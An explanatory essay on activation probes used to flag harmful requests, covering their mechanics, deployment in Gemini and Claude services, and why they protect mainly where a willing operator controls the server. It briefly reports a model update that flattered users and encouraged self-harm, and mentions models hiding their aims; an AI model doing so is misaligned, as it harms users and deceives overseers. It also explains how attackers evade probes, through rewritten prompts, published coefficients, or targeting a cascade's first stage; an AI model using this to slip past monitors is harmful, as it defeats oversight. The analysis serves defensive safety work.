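# Why activation probes protect only closed-weight deployments

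## What activation probes are and what it means to control the server

An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of a request, such as a malicious purpose, from the internal numbers a language model computes while processing it. Companies that run large language models use probes to flag requests. When a probe's score is high enough, the software around the model can stop the answer, send the exchange to a slower and more accurate checker, or log it for human review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect cyberattack requests. Researchers at Anthropic have developed probes to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

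Probes are attractive mostly because the model computes its internal numbers anyway, so a probe adds only a short calculation at the end. But a probe works only if somebody runs it alongside the model and the model keeps producing the kind of numbers the developer trained the probe on. How much these requirements restrict the use of probes matters a good deal to developers who are deciding whether to let anyone download their models.

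### How a probe scores a prompt

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an adjustment for each token, partly from the tokens before it, and adds the adjustment to that token's vector. Engineers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to pick the next token of its answer. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

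The intermediate values are the model's activations. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 4,000 residual-stream vectors, one for each token at each layer. Each vector contains 3,584 numbers in the smallest of the four base models in Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), and 5,120 in the two largest.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to study what the layers of image-recognition networks contribute, a purpose unrelated to safety. They attached a simple classifier to each layer and measured how well it could name the object in a picture. In one network, ResNet-50, the classifier's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network and made sure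 that measuring the network didn't influence it. This separation is useful for measurement but a drawback in a safeguard, because the network works just as well with the probe removed.

To build a probe for harmful requests, a developer collects requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the finished model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The model does not change. Tsatsos says a few hundred examples can be enough for a basic probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million labelled pieces of conversation.

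The simplest form of the classifier is the linear probe, which consists of a list of coefficients w, one for each number in the activation x, and a single offset b. To compute the score, w·x + b, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by its coefficient, adds up the products, and adds b. The system flags a request if its score is at or above a threshold.

Suppose a model's vectors held only three numbers, and a probe had w = (1.5, −0.5, 1) and b = −2. A request for help breaking into a bank's network produces the activation (2, −1, 0.5). Its score is

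1.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 − 2 = 2.

A request for a bread recipe produces (0.5, 1, 0.2) and scores 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.55. Many probes convert the raw score s to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which here gives about 0.88 for the break-in and 0.18 for the bread. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the break-in request and lets the bread request through.

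As Tsatsos points out, a linear probe's score depends only on the component of the activation that lies along w. The direction in which an activation moves therefore affects the score more than the distance does. If some change to the model moved the break-in request in the example from (2, −1, 0.5) to (3, 2, 0.5), the raw score would still be 2. A smaller move, to (0.8, 0, 0.5), would lower it to −0.3, or 0.43 after conversion, and the request would pass.

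Real prompts contain many tokens, so the developer also has to decide which tokens' vectors the probe uses. Some probes use the vector at the last token of the prompt, and others average over several tokens or take the highest score anywhere in the text. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live traffic and includes a small demonstration that uses the last prompt token. Khatri attached a linear toxicity probe to GPT-2, an old and small language model, and set the threshold at 0.5. A polite remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model answered it. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the answer after one token. The probe classified only about 78% of held-out comments correctly, and Khatri does not present it as a usable toxicity detector.

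Larger probes are more complex but still tiny next to the model. Alfano and colleagues built one with about 350,000 trainable parameters, less than a millionth of the size of the model it reads. It compresses each activation to 64 features and keeps a running memory from token to token, so its score can reflect earlier parts of a long session.

### Measuring how well a probe works

Two error measures depend on where the operator sets the threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, and raising the threshold does the opposite.

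A probe might score four harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless ones at 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones, so the detection rate is 75% and the false-positive rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The eight requests make 16 harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every harmful request scores above every harmless one.

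This makes AUC convenient for comparing probes but risky as a description of a working alarm. If all eight scores are halved, their ranking stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.875. But the highest score is now 0.45, so a threshold left at 0.5 catches nothing. Anyone who looked only at AUC would miss a model update that shifted scores in this way.

Alfano and colleagues, who work at the company Reflection AI, give a real case of one probe at two thresholds. Their probe reads Reflection's model Beam and looks for cyber misuse in long sessions where the model uses software tools. They divided the sessions into chunks, each covering a request, an action or an explanation. With a strict setting, chosen so that at most 1% of harmless sessions in a calibration set would raise an alarm, the probe detected 65.0% of harmful chunks in the test set and flagged 1.59% of harmless ones. With a looser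 setting, based on a 5% limit, it detected 93.1% and flagged 10.83%. The probe was identical in both cases, and so was its ranking score of 0.884. (That score is a partial AUC, which counts only the range of false-positive rates up to 10% and rescales the result so that chance is still 0.5.)

The 10.83% figure overstates how often the probe would flag ordinary users. At the looser setting, it flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in sessions that also contained harmful ones, but only 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless sessions. Even so, a service with a million harmless requests a day and a false-positive rate of 1% would have 10,000 false alarms daily, which is why operators care so much about exactly where the threshold is set.

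### Weights and what a download includes

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model by loading its weights, carrying out the calculations and returning the answers. The operator is whoever controls the serving stack. This may be the model's developer, a hosting company, a business customer or an individual with a powerful enough computer.

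With a closed-weight model, the weights stay with the developer and its chosen hosts, and users only send requests and receive answers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can then run the model on their own computers or cloud accounts, study it, modify it and share it. The developer cannot recall the copies or make sure that users adopt later fixes. For example, Reflection AI released the weights of its 501-billion-parameter model Beam on October 16, 2026, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

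Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as content filters and a user interface. A user who downloads the weights gets the model. The filters, logs and alarms in the developer's own service are parts of the system, and the user gets them only if the developer publishes them separately and the user installs them.

Users who hold the weights commonly alter them in one of the following ways.

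- **Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on new data, for instance legal documents or a company's support conversations. It changes the weights and therefore the activations.
- **A LoRA adapter** (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) is the cheapest common form of fine-tuning. The user leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter may consist of two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The software multiplies the two together and adds the result to the original table. The adapter holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original, but the model computes with the sum, so the activations change here too.
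- **Quantisation** stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. A model with 32 billion weights then needs about 16 gigabytes for them instead of 64. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), an open-weight model, comes in a 16-bit version for further training and a separate 4-bit version for deployment. Quantisation teaches the model nothing new, but it rounds the weights, and the rounding moves the activations somewhat.

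Some developers of closed-weight models offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers fine-tune a model without downloading its weights. Customers supply the training data, and the developer trains and runs the resulting model. This changes the weights, but the developer still controls the server.

### Three places to put a safeguard

A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests usually starts by training it to do so. Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects are included in every download and work on any server. But Kramár and colleagues turned to monitoring because current training methods do not hold up well enough against determined attackers, and Bengio and colleagues report that people with access to the weights can undo safety training by fine-tuning the model again.

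A text classifier is a second model that reads the prompt, the answer or both. It needs nothing from inside the first model, so it works with any model, including one that its user can reach only over the internet. However, Kramár and colleagues note that a classifier about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of serving each request.

A probe avoids most of that computation by reusing the model's own. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no additional computation. But a probe is not part of the model it reads. In the library that Khatri describes, a trained probe is a separate file, with a short record of the layer, activation type and token position it uses. The serving software has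 to load that file and give the probe access to the model's activations as the model runs.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Comes with the weights? | What retraining the model can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes | Weaken or remove it |
| Text classifier | Beside the model | No | Little directly, since it reads only text |
| Activation probe | In the serving stack, reading the model | No | Change the activations it reads |

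The probe compares worst on these two counts. Like a text classifier, it is not included when someone downloads the weights, and like refusal training, it can be affected by changes to them.

### The claim and its two parts

The claim to test is that a probe protects only where a willing operator controls the serving stack. A willing operator runs the probe, keeps it matched to the current weights and acts on its alarms. The claim combines two separate problems, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

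The first problem is that whoever runs the model can leave the probe out, and the model will answer as before. Improving the probe's accuracy does not help, because even a perfect probe detects nothing unless it is loaded. Whether the operator leaves it out depends on who they are and what they want.

The second is misfit, where the probe still runs but the model has changed and the old coefficients or threshold no longer suit its activations. This can happen even when the operator cooperates fully. Misfit varies in degree, and a changed model need not break a probe. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models derived from each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, so this result doesn't show whether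 a threshold chosen on the old model would still flag the right requests on the new one.

The two problems can occur separately. A developer that offers hosted fine-tuning has no reason to omit its own probe, but the probe may fit some customers' models badly. A private user who runs unmodified open weights has a model that the original probe would fit, but no obligation to run the probe. Someone who downloads a model to fine-tune it for cyberattacks creates both problems.

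Public weights and loss of control over the server usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Beam's weights are public, yet a hosting company with a copy of Reflection's probe can choose to monitor its own customers with it. Conversely, a thief who copied a closed model's weights could run the model on a private server without a probe.

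## How a probe works inside a hosted service

A probe is easiest to run when one company holds the weights, operates the servers and answers users over the internet. Google and Anthropic work this way, and their researchers have published detailed accounts of how they built probes for their own models.

### From a request to a score

Suppose a user of such a service asks for help breaking into a bank's network. The serving stack inserts the request into a fixed prompt format, which usually includes the company's instructions and markers for where each speaker's turn begins. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decoding).

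The probe can read residual-stream vectors in both phases. Kramár and colleagues use the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model their probes monitor. A linear probe gives each token j its own score, s_j, but the service has to make one decision. The simplest way to combine, or pool, the scores of a prompt's n tokens is mean pooling, which takes their average:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

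Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose the request about the bank takes up 60 tokens that score 5 each, and harmless text scores −1 per token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (60 × 5 − 40) / 100 = 2.6. If the user adds the same 60 tokens to program code, for a total of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −0.9996, almost the same as for harmless code alone.

Sliding-window smoothing avoids this by averaging only the latest M tokens at each position t:

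z_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−M+1}) / M

The system raises an alarm if z_t reaches the threshold at any token. A window inside the harmful passage has a mean of 5 however much code surrounds the passage. One stray high-scoring token has little effect, because its neighbours pull the average down. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Anthropic's Claude models with windows of 16 tokens. In live use they replace the window with an exponential moving average, e_t = αs_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1}, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The software then stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

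Using the highest score anywhere in a prompt makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they contain more windows. If each of 900,000 windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a harmless prompt would trigger the alarm about 59% of the time. Real windows overlap, so the true figure would differ, but a probe for long prompts clearly needs a very low false-alarm rate per window on ordinary text.

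### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on material that differed from the training data. The harmless test prompts included coding requests, legitimate questions about cybersecurity, and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens because they contained whole code repositories. The harmful ones included similarly long prompts, conversations that became malicious only after several turns, known jailbreaks, and requests that another model had rewritten to get past the monitor.

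The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. They used the same weights to summarise the test results in a single error figure. For comparison, they gave Gemini models written instructions to classify the prompts.

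| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe missed almost every long attack. The moving average found nearly all of them but flagged more than one in eight of the long harmless prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it would be unusable as the only check.

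An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, which lets it concentrate on the suspicious ones. But the weights are shares of a fixed total, so hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still drown out a short passage. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected applies the learned weights within windows of ten tokens. For a window ending at position t, the score is

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j,

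where v_j is the token's score, α_j is its weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens. The probe reports the highest v̄_t in the prompt. Before this step, a small neural network transforms each activation, so this probe is no longer linear.

Another solution, training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts, gave a slightly lower error of 2.38%. But training required 22 times the resources, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and produced one with an error of 2.53%, about the same as the hand-designed probe.

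Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. One variant of the windowed probe had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. These results don't support their claim that the variant outperforms all the language models they tested. Because the error bars are wide, the best probes seem comparable to the larger classifiers, and they are far cheaper.

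### Combining a probe with a larger classifier

The service doesn't have to choose between a cheap monitor and an accurate one. In a cascade, the probe scores every request and a language-model classifier checks only the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if S ≤ τ₁, the request passes;
- if τ₁ < S < τ₂, the larger classifier decides;
- if S ≥ τ₂, the system flags the request without a further check.

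Monitoring a request takes, on average, roughly C_probe + f × C_classifier of compute, where f is the share of requests that the larger classifier checks. In Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap monitors, Cunningham and colleagues assumed for illustration that a moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, and a large separate classifier 25%. If the probe sends 5% of requests to the classifier, monitoring uses 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%, of the main model's compute.

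When the Gemini probe was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lowest with Flash checking about 8% of requests, and it was lower than for either classifier alone. A cascade of the two could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Cunningham and colleagues, who found a similar result in 2025, suggested that the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the weaker one removes many harmless requests that the stronger one would have flagged. The error bars in the Gemini study overlap at most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

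Anthropic's newer system uses the probe a little differently. It reads activations from all of the model's layers and scores the conversation continuously while the model writes. A high score doesn't block the answer but sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores:

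z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe's score still counts at this point because it adds information. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another text classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also caught more of these attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores.

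Training such a probe raises a problem that doesn't occur with finished prompts, because the labels cover whole exchanges but the probe has to score them as they unfold. Two conversations may open with the same harmless question, and only one may later become harmful. With ordinary training, the opening would appear under both labels, and the probe would learn to score it near 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to e^(z_t), so positions that the probe already scores as harmless hardly count. The probe can then rate the opening as safe without a penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily.

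The finished system ran in a shadow deployment on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring real requests without acting on the results. Out of every million requests, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5%) and the complete system flagged 500 (0.05%). An operator can tolerate many false alarms from the probe when each one only leads to some extra computation.

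According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system of this kind added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The new one adds about 1%. This comparison gives the probe too much credit, because Anthropic changed several other things as well. The paper also compares four versions that its authors built and tested themselves:

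| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Production traffic flagged | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

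The probe's clear contribution is to cut compute overhead from 27.8% to 3.5%. It didn't lower the flag rate, which was already 0.036% without it. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last two systems. At the rate found for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising.

### Attackers who adapt

The vulnerability counts come from red-teaming, in which Anthropic paid people to attack the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found one, after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight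 questions at that level.

This is much better evidence than a fixed test set, because the testers could keep changing their approach, but it still has limits. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe either, yet experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

In the Gemini tests, the selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks but 42.46% of the requests that another model had rewritten to evade detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of the rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible.

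In Google's test, the probe was easier to evade than a classifier that read only the text, so reading activations does not seem to provide robustness by itself. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That may be true of Anthropic's own system, which monitors answers as well as prompts and covers a different subject from Google's.

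A cascade also lets attackers target the probe alone, because a harmful request that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues raised this concern in 2025, when they had tested their low-compute monitors only on attacks aimed at other systems. An operator can lower the threshold and spend more compute on checks, but can't rely on the larger classifier to catch everything the probe misses.

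### What Anthropic runs now

Probes have moved into regular use since these studies. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic protects Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, against cyber misuse with a probe that screens activations on all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. In the model's system card, a report that accompanies its release, Anthropic says that these safeguards match those of the more capable Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5 probably also uses a probe, although "match" may refer only to what the safeguards block.

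A hosted service can respond to an alarm by blocking the request or by passing it to a weaker model. Fable 5 can hand high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less able to do damage.

The later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers still block some harmless requests, because it chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. It can offer two levels of protection for one set of weights because it controls the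 software around each copy.

### Getting activations out of a fast inference engine

Google and Anthropic can build probes into their own serving systems. Many other operators use a ready-made inference engine, a program that runs a model quickly for many users at once. vLLM, one of the most popular, is open source and doesn't expose activations by default.

The reasons are speed and memory, as *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains. Graphics processors (GPUs) run a model fastest when they replay a recorded sequence of operations, known as a CUDA graph, without waiting for the computer's main processor. The usual way to read an activation is to attach a hook, a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain layer. An ordinary hook hands control back to the main processor, which breaks the replay.

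Memory is also tight. The engine normally reuses an activation's memory soon after the next operation has finished with it, and sets aside much of the rest for data about conversations in progress. Keeping activations for longer leaves room for fewer users. Moving them to the computer's main memory takes time because the link between it and the GPU has limited capacity. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, for which four layers' activations from a model with 4,096 numbers per vector take up 268 megabytes. Most vLLM users never need these activations, so its developers insisted that any feature for extracting them must not slow down normal operation.

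Copying activations inefficiently can severely slow a service's responses. Yu and colleagues tested an early version of vLLM Hook, a plug-in maintained by IBM researchers, by having it copy activations from every layer to main memory. Even at one request per second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token of an answer. Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, first copies the activations to a reserved area on the GPU, then moves them out in the background. It added about 6% to response times under moderate load. In a check on a small Qwen model, reading the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical.

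*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the plug-in, which builds the copying step into the CUDA graph itself. The operator writes a configuration file that specifies the model and which layers and token positions to read. A component called a worker collects the activations inside the engine, and a separate analyzer turns them into a score or verdict. In one example, a probe monitors an AI agent, a model that takes actions with software tools. Before the agent acts, the probe estimates whether its next action would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Ko and colleagues report that capturing activations this way slows decoding only slightly. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, also runs probes and supports models split across several GPUs.

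Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had built-in activation extraction, but it isn't a ready-made safeguard. Operators have to switch it on, and the first version saved only the prompt's activations and wrote them to disk. vLLM's documentation page *Hidden State Extraction* recommends it for training other models and for offline analysis. In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, the developers of DMI-Lib measured a 20% to 42% drop in prefill speed with vLLM's method and 2% to 14% with their own. They have an obvious interest in the comparison, though the gap is large.

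Most of this overhead comes from exporting activations, which a finished probe doesn't require. The serving software can compute the score on the GPU and send out only the result. For one layer of Schmitt-Ulms's example, that means sending about 16 kilobytes of scores instead of 67 megabytes of activations. The main obstacle for an operator is therefore engineering work inside the serving software. The probe itself needs little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

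### What the operator must control

For the probe to work, the operator must have access to the activations, know the exact weights and prompt format, and be able to stop an answer and change the probe later.

Access has to cover every route people use to reach the model. Anthropic controls its own servers, but from May 2025 to April 2026 its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that outside evaluators of its models' hacking abilities work with reduced safeguards. Customers who exchange only text with the service can't access the activations, so they can't add a missing probe themselves.

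The operator must also know which weights are running so that the probe matches them. Cunningham and colleagues experimented with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in the production system reads Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt format must match too. For one probe in their 2025 study, the software ends each prompt with a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the activation at the question's last token. If a host left the question out or put other text after it, the probe would read a different kind of activation from the one it was trained on.

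A probe's alarm prevents harm only if the software between the model and the user can act on it in time. If the probe scores the prompt, the service can withhold the answer before the first token appears. If the probe monitors the answer, the service must be able to interrupt it, since most chat services show users the text as the model writes it. A plug-in that only saves activations for later analysis might help the operator find and ban an abuser, but the abuser would already have the answer.

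Finally, the operator must be able to replace the probe or change its threshold, because attackers learn to evade it, harmless users complain and rules change. A new version of the model can also need a new threshold. On a hosted service, a revised probe applies to every user as soon as the operator installs it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false positives compared with Fable 5's launch and began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code, without users having to install anything.

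## What happens to the probe when others run the model

A person who downloads an open-weight model typically receives the weights, a description of the model's architecture and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. An inference engine such as vLLM can answer requests with these alone. The probe is a separate file, so a user who loads only the weights runs the model without it and doesn't have to find or disable anything.

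A malicious user with a private copy has no reason to add the probe back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of safeguards outside the model, which anyone who has the model can trivially disable. The survey covers only safeguards that apply to open releases and that users cannot trivially disable. It leaves out output filters for this reason, and the same criteria would also exclude probes.

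Releasing the weights also takes away the developer's ability to correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it could not recall the copies. Likewise, a probe on other people's computers stays at whatever version they installed, even after attackers have learned to evade it.

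The developer also cannot monitor downloaded copies centrally, because users' prompts never reach it. On its own service, a company can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse across accounts and ban people who break its rules. Even if someone running a downloaded model chooses to install the probe, only that person sees its alarms.

### Publishing the probe with the weights

A developer could publish the probe too, along with its threshold, the layer and token position it reads, the prompt format it expects and the code to run it. This would help people who want a probe but lack the data or skill to train one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make this case for add-on safeguards in general. They accept that anyone with the weights can bypass these safeguards, but argue that the safeguards still prevent accidental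 misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems.

The developer could also write the probe into the code that normally loads the model, so that it runs by default. More of the honest users would then have it. But users can edit that code, and many inference engines take only the weights from the download and use their own code for each architecture, so some people would lose the probe without knowing it existed.

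Publishing a probe makes it easier to evade for anyone else who relies on it. An attacker who has the model's weights and the probe's coefficients and threshold can privately calculate a prompt's exact score and check whether a host using that probe would flag it. On a hosted service, an attacker usually learns only whether a request went through, and too many alarms may get the account banned. Bengio and colleagues raise a related concern, that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A host can make evasion harder by training its own probe and keeping it secret, though a prompt that evades one probe may well evade another that reads the same activations.

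Publishing the probe therefore seems worthwhile mainly as a convenience for operators who choose to run it. Hosts that expect determined attackers should not rely on the public version.

### How much control each safeguard needs

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, sort safeguards into four groups, which differ in how much control the developer or provider needs over the place where the model runs:

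- **Limiting capabilities** means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing documents about biological weapons from its training data, or trying to make a trained model forget such material.
- **Aligning behaviour** means training the model to refuse harmful requests.
- **Control** covers measures that work even if the model is both capable of harm and willing to do it. Dombrowski and colleagues put content filters here, along with trusted models that edit suspicious outputs and probes that detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims.
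- **Access protocols** keep malicious people from using the model at all, and allow a provider to withdraw it.

Anyone who has the weights also gets the effects of the first two. Control measures, however, require software between the user and the model, and access protocols require someone who can deny users access.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can filter its customers' requests, run a probe on them and close customers' accounts. These customers see only a text interface, as they would with a closed model, so they cannot remove the probe. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that control measures cannot constrain the inputs and outputs of open-weight models, because malicious users can access these models directly. That is true of a person running a private copy, but too broad a claim about open-weight models in general.

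### Who controls the server

Whether a probe offers protection therefore depends on the deployment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer of a model from the deployer who serves it, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. Any of them might be the adversary. Of the 20 ways to govern running models that the paper reviews, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

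The table applies the same question to probes. A "malicious user" here is someone who wants the model's help with something harmful.

| Where the model runs | Who could run a probe? | Would they want to? | Could a malicious user go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's service | The developer | Usually, to protect its reputation and limit legal risk | Yes, but to a different model |
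| Open model on a host that runs probes | The host | Yes | Yes, to another host or a private copy of the same model |
| Open model on a host that doesn't | The host | No, because of cost, customer demand or indifference | No need to |
| Company product built on an open model | The company, or the host it pays | Often, to protect the product | Yes, unless the target is the company's own data or tools |
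| Open model on a private computer | The user | Seldom | No need to |
| Closed model at a customer's site | The customer or the developer, depending on who manages the software | Depends on the customer and the contract | No need to if the customer is malicious and manages the software |
| Stolen closed weights | The thief | No | No need to |

"Only closed-weight deployments" isn't literally true, because a willing host can run a probe on an open model, and someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without one. The last column still gives the phrase some support, since a malicious user blocked by one host can usually get the same open model from another, but can't do that with a closed model that only its developer serves.

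The number of malicious users a probe actually stops depends on how many come to a monitored server, how many of those it catches and how many of the people it catches then give up:

share stopped = c × d × (1 − r),

where c is the share of malicious users who come to a monitored server, d is the share of these that the probe catches, and r is the share of those caught who continue on an unmonitored copy. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an open model, 400 of them use monitored hosts, the probe catches 90% of these, and three-quarters of those it catches move elsewhere. The probe catches 360 people but stops only 90. A better probe that caught 99% would stop 99. If instead only half of those caught moved elsewhere, the original probe would stop 180. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a more accurate probe adds little when the alternatives are easy to reach.

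How easy that is depends partly on the model's size. Reflection's Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, needs about 250 gigabytes of memory for its weights even at 4 bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Everyone else may have to use a hosting service, so hosts that monitor their customers could matter a good deal.

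Users can get around the size barrier, which smaller models don't face, in two ways. They can rent powerful machines and install the model on them, which makes the user, not the cloud company, the operator. They can also look for a more permissive host. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), altered copies of open models persist after the original is taken down, and one commercial service openly sells access to uncensored models.

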